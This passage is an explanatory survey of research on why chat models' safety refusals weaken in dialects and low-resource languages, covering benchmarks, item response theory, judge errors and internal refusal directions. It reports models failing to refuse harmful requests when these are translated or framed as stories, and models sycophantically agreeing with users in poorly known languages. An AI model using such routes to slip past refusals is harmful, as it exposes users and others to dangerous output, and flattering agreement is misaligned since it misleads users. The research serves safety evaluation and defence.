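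A much simpler classifier, which used only the frequencies of words and short letter sequences, scored 0.93 overall on the safe-or-unsafe task, so surface features largely predict the labels in this dataset. A model given safety training on similar data could learn to tie refusal to particular words. The classifier's results do not show that a chatbot would do so, or that it would refuse less in Moroccan. They are more relevant to services that screen prompts with a guard model, since a guard with this weakness would miss more harmful Moroccan prompts and block more harmless ones.

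### Plain translations into Chinese varieties

Chinese is similarly split between standard Mandarin and regional varieties such as Cantonese and Shanghainese. Linguists often treat these as separate languages, because speakers of one cannot readily understand another. Classical Chinese is an old written form that nobody speaks in daily life.

Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, compared plain translations of 50 harmful English prompts into all of these. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner answered them in May 2026, and GPT-4o also served as the judge. Xu ran the English and Mandarin versions three times, which accounts for the ranges in the table of unsafe-response rates:

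| Version of the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0–2% | 2% |
| Mandarin | 2–6% | 2% |
| Classical Chinese | 2% | 8% |
| Shanghainese | 2% | 4% |
| Cantonese | 2% | 0% |

Both models almost always avoided a harmful answer in every variety. Across both models and all runs, the rates of unsafe answers were 1.7% in English, 2.7% in Mandarin and 3.0% in the other three varieties combined. Unsafe answers were far more common elsewhere in the study, but those high rates did not depend on dialect. A second judge, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, re-scored 151 of the answers to plain prompts and rated 2.0% unsafe, compared with GPT-4o's 3.3%, so the low rates were not specific to one judge.

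With 50 prompts, each unsafe answer adds two percentage points. The highest figure, 8% for classical Chinese, represents four answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%. Xu had a language model translate the prompts. Xu also translated answers in Shanghainese and Cantonese into Mandarin and then English before judging them, which may have made some look less harmful than they were.

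*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Cantonese, describing the safety of two models as "reasonably good" on privacy, sensitive information and intellectual property. One reason might be that written Cantonese shares most of its characters with Mandarin, so words that signal harm often look the same in both.

These results are evidence against a large gap for plain requests in Chinese varieties, at least in the two models Xu tested, but they don't rule out a small one. Across all its prompts, Qwen 3.8 gave unsafe answers one to two percentage points more often in regional Arabic than in standard Arabic. A gap of that size would mean about one extra unsafe answer in a test the size of Xu's.

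## What do comparisons between whole languages show about the cause?

Changing the language of a request alters its wording far more than changing the dialect does. A request in Yoruba shares almost no words with the same request in English, so if refusal depends on the wording of mostly English safety data, a drop in refusals should be easier to detect between languages than between dialects. The available samples are also much larger, and one comparison of ten languages covers 1.9 million answers.

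Comparisons between languages are an imperfect guide to dialects, though, because switching languages changes more than the wording. A model may understand Yoruba much less well than African American English, and a translator may alter the meaning of a prompt. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* found that safety training carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. A dialect is usually even closer to the standard variety of its language, so switching to a dialect probably weakens refusals less, if at all, than switching to an unrelated language.

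A lower refusal rate in another language could have at least five causes:

- The model understands the request but does not apply what it learned about refusing in English. This is weak safety transfer.
- The model does not understand the request and replies with something irrelevant.
- The translator changed the meaning, so the model received a milder or more confusing request.
- The request refers to places, institutions or kinds of harm that the safety data did not cover.
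- The model did refuse, but the person or program that labelled its answer made a mistake.

The claim that models rely on surface cues depends on the first of these. Unfamiliar cultural content concerns norms of conduct, and it can make models refuse less often in standard English too.

### Refusals in African languages

Yong and colleagues (2023), Deng and colleagues (2024) and Shen and colleagues (2024) had already found weaker safety behaviour in low-resource languages, in GPT-4 and other models of the time. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, looked for the same weakness in four West African languages. He gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 harmful prompts in each language and matched them with English prompts that had the same harmful aim. His measure, Refusal Centroid Drift, is the share of English refusals that disappear in language L:

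RCD(L) = 1 − R<sub>L</sub>/R<sub>EN</sub>,

where R<sub>L</sub> and R<sub>EN</sub> are the refusal rates in the two languages. The approximate results from January 2026 were:

| Language | Refusal rate | Refusal Centroid Drift |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0 |
| Yoruba | 55% | 0.39 |
| Igbo | 50% | 0.44 |
| Hausa | 40% | 0.56 |
| Igala | 35% | 0.61 |

The drift values here follow the formula. The paper prints lower ones, from 0.35 to 0.55, which are simple differences between the two rates.

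These drops are large, but the experiment cannot show that language caused them. The English prompts were blunt requests, whereas the others set the request in a story, a historical account or a traditional custom. Faruna did this deliberately, to see whether the model would respond to the intent behind a request. He believes that language mattered more than framing, but he gives no refusal rate for English prompts with the same framing. His software also identified refusals mainly by searching for English phrases, so it could have counted a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. Each language had 14 prompts, so one prompt changes the refusal rate by about seven percentage points, and neighbouring languages in the table differ by only about one prompt.

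*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of language and cultural content separately in seven African languages: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba. The first set of prompts contained direct translations of 100 harmful English prompts from a standard test. For the second set, native speakers adapted the same prompts to African settings in English before translation. The third set contained 343 new prompts by writers in Nigeria. Every prompt also had an English version for comparison. GPT-4.1 labelled each answer as a refusal, a harmful answer or a deflection, meaning a reply that neither refused nor did what the user asked.

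Across 16 models and all three sets, the average refusal rate was 78.1% in English and 62.7% in the African languages. Deflections accounted for most of the difference, rising from 6.1% to 20.1%, while harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. Akinode and colleagues conclude that poor comprehension is the main problem.

The separate prompt sets give a less reassuring picture. For the nine models with results by set, the averages were as follows, with the African figures covering six languages:

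| Prompts | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Harmful answer, English | Harmful answer, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translations | 92.4% | 74.9% | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| Adapted to African settings | 76.0% | 59.9% | 17.0% | 20.5% |
| Newly written | 69.8% | 57.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% |

Direct translation is the closest match to a change of dialect, because the content stays the same. It lowered refusals by 17.5 percentage points, and harmful answers accounted for more than half of that drop. Eight of the nine models gave more harmful answers than they did in English. The rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 32% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 2% to 3.5% for the larger Claude Opus 4.8. Averaged over the nine models, the rate was 8.6% in Swahili, which has the most text available of the seven languages, and 22.4% in Yoruba.

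Adapting the prompts to African settings lowered refusals by 16.4 points even when the prompts stayed in English. Both adapting and translating them lowered refusals by 32.5 points, close to the sum of the two separate effects. Some of the drop that Faruna measured could therefore have come from the framing of his prompts. The adapted prompts also contained more names and local details than the originals, and some may simply have been harder to recognise as harmful.

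The newly written prompts show no increase in harmful answers, but the way the team selected them probably hides part of any gap. The team screened the English versions with GPT-5.2 and dropped those it readily refused, which lowers refusal rates in English more than in languages without screening.

### Four parameters instead of one rate

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to separate several causes statistically. An exam board might use this method to work out whether a wrong answer was due to a weak student or a hard question. Here the students are chatbots, the questions are harmful prompts, and a correct answer is a safe one.

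Zhang and colleagues tested 16 chatbots from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most of them at several settings for how randomly they choose words, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 prompts in ten languages, ten times. The prompts came from MultiJail, an existing dataset whose languages range from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese.

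In simplified form, the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(θ − β − γ − τ),

where σ is the same function as in the toy model of refusal. Robustness, θ, belongs to the chatbot and is the same in every language. Prompt hardness, β, is how difficult the prompt is to handle safely in English. Language difficulty, γ, applies to every prompt in a given language. The cross-lingual gap, τ, applies to one prompt in one language, and captures any difficulty that the other three leave unexplained. Both γ and τ are zero in English.

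Suppose that a chatbot has a robustness of 3 and that two prompts each have a hardness of 1. In another language, γ is 0.5, and one of the prompts has a gap of 2:

| Case | θ − β − γ − τ | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Either prompt in English | 3 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 2 | 88% |
| Prompt without a gap, other language | 3 − 1 − 0.5 − 0 = 1.5 | 82% |
| Prompt with a gap, other language | 3 − 1 − 0.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 38% |

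Most of the drop to a 60% average in the other language comes from a single prompt, so the average makes the weakness look broader than it is. A developer would need to find out what is unusual about that prompt.

The full formula also multiplies the whole expression by a number for each prompt, because some prompts distinguish safe chatbots from unsafe ones more sharply than others. Another term, δ, adjusts a chatbot's robustness in a particular language. In the example, a δ of +0.5 would cancel the language difficulty and bring the 82% back to 88%.

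The data alone cannot separate γ from τ. If every prompt were harder in Swahili by the same amount, the difference could be attributed to the language or to each prompt separately. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that their gaps were close to zero. In simulations, this selection worked well when some prompts were harder in other languages and some were easier. It did worse than choosing prompts at random when half of all prompts had gaps and every gap went in the same direction. The estimates of τ are therefore better for finding unusual prompts than for measuring how much harder a language is overall.

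Even so, the languages with the least text had the largest shares of difficult prompts. Excluding the 40 reference prompts, 44% of prompts were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English by more than the language's general effect. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. But a prompt's language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. Most of the variation came from particular combinations of prompt and language. Similarly, individual answers changed between standard and Lebanese Arabic while the overall rate stayed the same.

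Chatbots were also less consistent in low-resource languages, where the ten answers to a prompt more often included both safe and unsafe ones. GPT-4 Turbo was similarly inconsistent in African American English.

### Models that are less safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations. Many configurations are versions of the same model, so a fairer count is 6 of 16 models: all four versions of Grok, the one DeepSeek model and one of the two Claude models. If weak safety transfer were universal, English should be the safest language for every model.

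Grok accounts for most of the pattern. Its average unsafe-response rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. To check whether poor comprehension explained these differences, Zhang and colleagues had another language model flag replies that showed a failure to understand the language. It flagged 2.2% of Grok's answers, and removing them changed the unsafe-response rates by less than one percentage point.

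*TukaBench* offers some independent support. Grok 4.3 gave harmful answers to 17.9% of English prompts and 11.6% of prompts in African languages. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points the other way. It uses separate prompts for ten countries, each in one main language. Grok 4.20 gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the American prompts and 21% to 48% of those for the other nine countries. These results do not directly contradict the others, because the prompts differed between countries and the model was a different version, but they suggest that Grok is not consistently less safe in English.

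Nobody has explained the pattern. The MultiJail prompts were first written in English, and people who write harmful prompts may choose wording that works especially well in the original language. Zhang and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, partly because they found the same pattern in 22 of 53 configurations on a second dataset, XSafety. However, XSafety also began with English prompts, so that result alone cannot settle the question. They also suggest that the companies may have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety. A model with weak safeguards in English refuses fewer harmful prompts to begin with, so its refusals have less room to fall when the prompts are translated.

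### Mistranslation and cultural content

A bad translation can make a model seem less safe than it is. If a translator turns a harmful request into a milder one, the model may reasonably answer it, and the test may record that as a failure. Native speakers rated 945 of the MultiJail translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found 40 that were poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems. One Bengali version replaced the word for illegal drugs with a word for medicine.

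These errors mattered for a few prompts but not for the overall pattern. Low-rated translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ across all prompts. Vague wording does not seem to explain the gaps either. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading, which is surprising in a dataset of harmful requests, but these ratings did not correlate significantly with τ.

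To look for cultural causes, Zhang and colleagues selected 30 cases in which the translation was perfect but the gap was still extreme. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some of these prompts referred to things that mean little outside the United States, such as Social Security numbers. In five of the 12, the request also came across differently in the other language, for example as less threatening or more formal. The sample is small and has no comparison group of ordinary prompts, so it is only weak evidence that cultural mismatches cause large gaps. The English results in *TukaBench* are stronger evidence, because adapting a prompt to an African setting lowered refusals without any translation.

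*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that literal translation also leaves out the metaphors and coded expressions that speakers use. Rating the quality of the translations cannot correct this omission, so a test made of translated prompts could miss the requests that a model is least likely to recognise. Rewriting standard prompts in a dialect has the same limitation, since some harmful dialect expressions have no counterpart in the standard variety.

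### Telling refusal from incomprehension

*XL-SafetyBench* separately reports a neutral-safe rate, the share of replies that are harmless only because they are irrelevant or incoherent, so that a model that doesn't understand a prompt isn't mistaken for a safe one. If a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts and has a neutral-safe rate of 60%, it properly refused only 30%.

Choi and colleagues compared 10 leading international models with 27 models that developers had built for particular countries. The prompts disguised their harmful purpose, so the failure rates are weak evidence about plain requests. The international models rarely gave irrelevant replies. Among the local models, those with fewer unsafe replies tended to give more irrelevant ones (correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a reply cannot be both unsafe and irrelevant, so a high rate of one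 limits the other. But four of the seven local models with unsafe-response rates below 35% gave more irrelevant replies than refusals. CroissantLLM, a French–English model, had an unsafe-response rate of only 8.0% and scored close to chance on a general knowledge test.

Harmless prompts can also reveal poor comprehension. *TukaBench* includes 100 of them, translated in the same way as the harmful ones. For the eight models with published results, deflections rose from 12.6% in English to 27.9% in the African languages, an increase of about 15 points, which is close to the increase on harmful prompts. Much of the deflection is therefore unrelated to safety training, and would presumably remain if a developer added more refusals in these languages.

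This seems to conflict with the 2.2% that Zhang and colleagues found for Grok, but the two measures differ. Their check counted only clear signs of a language barrier, such as a request for a translation. It would treat a reply that engaged with the subject but misread the request as normal, while *TukaBench* could count it as a deflection. Swahili is the only language in both studies, and it was the African language that models handled best.

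### Errors by the judge

Most of these studies use a language model to label the answers, and these judges have comprehension problems too. *TukaBench* compared GPT-4.1's labels with the majority label from three native speakers of each language, using answers from five models to the same 50 prompts. The two agreed on 79.8% of answers in Swahili, 69.5% in Hausa, 66.1% in Chichewa, 60.6% in Yoruba, 57.8% in Igbo and 57.0% in Amharic. Amharic has more text available than several of the others but uses its own script. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, did only slightly better overall, at about 70% and 68%, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1.

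The human labels also suggest that GPT-4.1 counted too many answers as refusals and too few as harmful. In this sample, people labeled 35% of answers as refusals and 33% as harmful. For the same five models and six languages, GPT-4.1's averages over the whole benchmark were 66% and 18%. The sample may have contained unusually difficult prompts, so the difference is not a clean measure of GPT-4.1's bias. But if GPT-4.1 often mislabels harmful answers in African languages, the true increase after translation is larger than the published one.

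Agreement was higher in Zhang and colleagues' study, where two human evaluators matched GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of 300 answers when the only labels were safe and unsafe. Choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among three, though, and both evaluators co-wrote the paper. They also judged the answers in most of the languages through Google Translate. When three language models labelled the same 9,450 answers, their labels differed only slightly more often for prompts with a large τ, so judge error does not explain most of the gaps.

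Weak agreement is a wider problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews research on LLM judges, including work that found their consistency across languages averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that allows for more than two sets of labels. A study that finds a gap between languages needs human labels in each language to rule out the judge as the cause.

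### Is the loss specific to safety?

If safety training fails to carry over to other languages, models' behavior should worsen more on dangerous topics than on harmless ones. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a similar prediction for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts. They gave six open models prompts in 38 languages on 33 topics, ranging from neutral subjects such as technology to dangerous ones such as illegal activities.

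The models did not write answers. For each prompt x, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, then calculated how probable the model found each:

S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(t<sub>i</sub> | x, t<sub><i</sub>),

where the sum runs over the N tokens t<sub>i</sub> of reply y. Dividing by N keeps longer replies from scoring lower simply because they are longer. If the agreeing reply scored higher, the model counted as sycophantic on that prompt. This avoids the problem of judging muddled text, because every reply is a fixed sentence.

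Qwen 2.5 7B chose the agreeing reply for 26.3% of prompts in languages with plenty of training text. The rate was 45.2% in five languages that are almost absent from instruction data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The increase was 18.2 percentage points on neutral topics and 19.8 on dangerous ones. Three of the other models also had increases within about two points of each other:

| Model | Increase on neutral topics (points) | Increase on dangerous topics (points) |
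|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 17.9 | 14.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| Sarvam-M | 34.6 | 40.9 |

Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure of safety training to give extra protection where it matters most. The results also fit the simpler explanation that the models understood these languages poorly. A model that understood neither reply would choose more or less at random, and its rate would move towards 50%, as Qwen's did. Random choice does not explain why some models agreed with more than 70% of dangerous prompts in Khmer or Lao, although one of two fixed replies can also score higher just because its words are more common.

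The results for Sarvam-M suggest that training data matters. Its developers built it for Indian languages, and it was no more sycophantic in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, than in the high-resource one. In the five languages outside its training, the rate rose to 56.8%. Shah and colleagues attribute part of this to tokenisation, because splitting words into many tokens was associated with more sycophancy in several models. But Sarvam-M differs from the other models in both its tokeniser and its training text, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

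Agreeing with an opinion is also a different behaviour from refusing a request, and a study of refusal reached a different conclusion. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured harmful and harmless requests separately and found that, in low-resource languages, models often answered harmful requests while continuing to answer harmless ones. This pattern does not fit a general breakdown. Using measurements inside models, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that refusal transfers between languages to varying degrees. A general breakdown and a specific loss of refusal probably both occur, in proportions that depend on how well a model knows the language.

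A change of style within standard English can also weaken refusal, as *Mood Matters* found for changes of sentence type.

### Prompts that mix English with another language

Speakers of African languages often combine them with English in one sentence, and *TukaBench* includes mixed versions of its newly written prompts. These may be a better guide to dialects than full translations are, because African American English and Singlish also keep most of their vocabulary in common with standard English. A language model drafted the mixed prompts, and people corrected them. The refusal rates for five of the models, averaged over the African languages, were:

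| Model | English | Mixed | African language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 63.4% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 82.7% | 75.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.2% | 75.9% | 70.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.1% | 64.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 70.9% |

Where translation had substantially lowered refusals, adding some English restored most of the lost refusals. Deflections became less common, and harmful answers also fell slightly on average in all five models.

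The English words may have helped the models understand the requests. They may also have been surface cues that the models learned to associate with refusal during English safety training. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, models should refuse almost as often in a dialect as in the standard variety if the dialect keeps the standard variety's key words.

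## Where inside the model is the refusal lost?

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. The reply alone rarely shows which, but anyone who runs an open model can record its internal calculations. If the toy model is right, the harm should register in those records even when the model answers the request.

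### Activations and directions

A chatbot processes a prompt in a series of layers, often around 30 in a small model. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Each token's activation also carries information about earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of a prompt can reflect the whole request.

To find how a model represents harm, researchers run it on a set of harmful prompts H and a set of harmless prompts B. They average the activations a(x) at one layer and one token position, then subtract:

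r = (1/|H|) Σ<sub>x∈H</sub> a(x) − (1/|B|) Σ<sub>x∈B</sub> a(x).

The resulting direction, r, points from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. Whatever the two sets share, such as their language, cancels out. Any other systematic difference between them, such as length or subject, remains in r along with harmfulness.

Two directions can differ in where they point and in how long they are. Cosine similarity measures only where they point: it is 1 for the same way, −1 for opposite ways and 0 for directions at right angles. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine near 0. The length, or norm, shows how far apart the two averages are. Both matter for the share of the English signal that another language L keeps:

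share kept = cos(r<sub>EN</sub>, r<sub>L</sub>) × |r<sub>L</sub>| / |r<sub>EN</sub>|.

Here is an invented example in two dimensions, where the English direction is (4, 0):

| Direction in the other language | Cosine with English | Length | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| (−1, 3) | −0.32 | 3.2 | −25% |

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this subtraction to English prompts in 13 open chat models and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, including one about the benefits of yoga, and removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful ones.

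A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague, and found that the directions differed. Steering a model along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so a single direction remains a useful simplification.

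### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A well-trained model refuses nearly every harmful request in English, so a direction computed from harmful and harmless English prompts could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting marker before the reply.

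At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered grouped with other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused grouped with other harmless ones. At the end of the markers, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. This held for all three models, two versions of Llama and one of Qwen. In Llama 2, the harm direction and the refusal direction had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

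To test whether the two directions also had different effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No". Adding the harm direction changed the models' answer to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harm direction therefore seems to change how the model assesses the request, while the refusal direction mainly pushes it towards a negative reply.

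A refusal may therefore fail because the harm signal is missing or weak, or because the harm signal is present but doesn't produce the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues saw the second failure even in English, where many of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered still registered internally as harmful.

### One refusal direction for many languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. The refusal directions were nevertheless close to parallel across languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut its failure rate to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The German and Thai directions worked about as well.

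If the languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain the failures. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in other languages than in English. They measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is 1 for two tight, distant clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama, English scored 0.50 and the four other languages they report scored between 0.22 and 0.32.

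But these scores do not track refusals well. Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 versus 0.22), although Llama refused almost all harmful requests in German and few in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to a harmful cluster that is compact but poorly separated. Poor separation may well contribute to the failures, but these scores don't establish that it does.

The choice of prompts may also have made the directions look more alike. Before computing each language's direction, Wang and colleagues dropped harmful prompts that the model showed little tendency to refuse. Their result therefore applies more to requests the model refuses in a given language than to harmful requests it fails to refuse.

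Ivanova extended the experiment to Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir in Qwen2.5 14B, which failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful prompts in English. Adding the English refusal direction had these effects:

| Language | Not refused before | Not refused after | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.07 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.05 |

Not all of these replies were harmful. Before the change, about 16% of the Belarusian replies were unsafe, and many of the Bashkir ones could have been muddled.

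Ivanova's results also show that the similarity between languages depends on the layer. At layer 30, which gave the most effective English direction, the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one, and the Tajik direction was also nearly at right angles to it. A comparison at layer 30 alone would have suggested that the languages had nothing in common, but the similarity to English peaked around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik.

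### Sarvam-30B, step by step

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a single model. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the main Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. Each layer except the lowest contains 128 small sub-networks called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. Kompella and Mahajan used harmful prompts and matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

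They first looked for where the model represents the language of a prompt. A simple classifier identified the language from the activations 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. Activations in the middle of the network therefore depend less on the prompt's language. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found an intermediate layer where shared meaning shapes the activations more than language does.

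Harm becomes detectable in the same middle layers and in nearly the same form in every language. At layer 11, the English harm direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which averaged 0.95 with one another. The signal was stronger in English, with a norm of 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, though these norms may not come from layer 11.

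Kompella and Mahajan then looked for the change that produces a refusal. They compared activations at the point where the model gives its verdict, subtracting the average for prompts it answered from the average for prompts it refused. The norm of this difference grew steadily, from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Its cosine with the harm direction never exceeded 0.10. As in the work by Zhao and colleagues, recognising harm and producing a refusal are different operations, and here refusal mostly forms near the output.

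Refusal may be uneven across languages because different experts respond to harmful prompts in each one. For each language and layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most closely related to whether a prompt was harmful. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on at least one. Two lists that share six of their ten experts, for example, have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. The average overlap between English and the Indian languages was 0.43 at layer 11, but by layer 18 it had fallen to 0.03, about what chance would give.

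The model thus seems to recognise harm with components shared across languages but produce refusals with components that differ by language. Safety training in English could then strengthen the components behind English refusals without doing much for the Hindi ones. Kompella and Mahajan rightly call this only a candidate explanation, because they did not test whether a change of experts causes failures. Layers near the output might use different experts in each language for reasons unrelated to safety.

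### Strengthening the harm signal

The best evidence that the harm signal matters comes from changing it. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful Indian-language prompts that Sarvam-30B had answered and added the harm direction at layer 10. When they added it during a single pass, the effect faded within about two layers and was gone at the output. When they added it for every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of these prompts, along with 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse only about 13% of the harmful prompts.

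The layer where the signal was added also mattered. In a comparison of layers, refusal returned in 80% to 93% of cases for layers 5 to 10, but in only 29% for layer 14. The decision to refuse seems to build up while the model reasons and to form before the late layers that put it into words. These figures are rough, though. Adding the signal at layer 10 with the same strength restored 80% of refusals in this comparison but 65% in the main test (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%).

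Refusals may fail partly because the harm signal is too weak to trigger them, although Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages is "not a detection failure". In their results, the model detects harm in every language, but the signal is about 1.5 to 1.7 times as strong in English. Refused and answered prompts also differed along the harm direction by up to 0.95 standard deviations, a gap they describe as weak but researchers in many fields would call large.

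In the toy model, raising the harm value h makes refusal more likely whether h was too low to begin with or unfamiliar wording had removed the contribution of s. Strengthening the signal is therefore a promising treatment for either problem, but its success in the experiment does not show which one caused the lost refusal.

Kompella and Mahajan also found that in layer 18, late in the network, the attention step, which combines information from different tokens, pushes against refusal, while the experts push towards it. Halving the attention step's contribution turned 54% of failures into refusals, and the model refused one of 35 harmless prompts. The change made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Amplifying the experts instead damaged its language much more.

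These findings come mainly from one model. A partial check on Qwen3-30B-A3B found a similar arrangement, including the collapse in expert overlap, and the model answered 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages, compared with 7% in English. That version of Qwen does not write out its reasoning, so the check could not test whether refusal builds up during generation. Another language model labelled most of the replies, and some tests used very few prompts.

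### A much weaker signal in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports a far lower level of sharing. Its researchers tested Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activation for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones, at the last token of the input, and calculated the share of the English signal that each language kept. These are the results at layer 16 for direct translations:

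| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%. Six are negative, meaning that harmful prompts moved slightly away from the English direction. The exception is Swahili in Llama, where the cosine with English was 0.46. Native speakers who read the models' replies also found that Llama refused more appropriately in Swahili than in the other African languages.

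The researchers suggest that the models understand the harmful requests but do not connect them to refusal. They point out that direct translations and versions adapted to local culture produced almost identical directions, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. But this similarity does not show that the models recognised the harm, because the researchers subtracted the same average for safe prompts from both. If the safe prompts differed from the harmful ones in length or subject, that difference would appear in both directions and raise the cosine.

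The models also often repeated the prompt, switched languages or produced broken Amharic script, which suggests poor comprehension. In at least one case, however, Mistral understood a harmful Swahili request well enough to comply in fluent Swahili. The models therefore seem to misunderstand some harmful requests and to understand others without refusing them, and the measurements of direction do not distinguish between these two failures.

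The researchers also tested whether the model still represents the harm, by training a classifier on safe and unsafe English prompts and applying it to the African languages. It often gave harmful prompts in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being unsafe. It did better on Swahili, even in Mistral, where the direction had pointed slightly the wrong way. A comparison of averages can therefore miss a harm signal that is still present.

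### Failure by language tier

*Minionese*, a workshop paper by Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), covers 18 languages in four tiers, from English, Spanish and Chinese in the first to Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní in the fourth. It uses 385 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt of similar structure. When the prompts were simply translated, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of the harmful ones in the top tier and more than 70% in the lower two, and it refused none in Yoruba. These figures again count every reply that is not a refusal, and the automatic coherence check would have passed a fluent reply on the wrong subject.

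Ifebi and colleagues trained a classifier for each language to distinguish harmful prompts from their harmless twins using the model's activations. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the top three tiers, which include Hindi and Swahili, the classifier scored at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. In Yoruba and Zulu, its score fell close to 0.5 in the late layers of all three models they tested.

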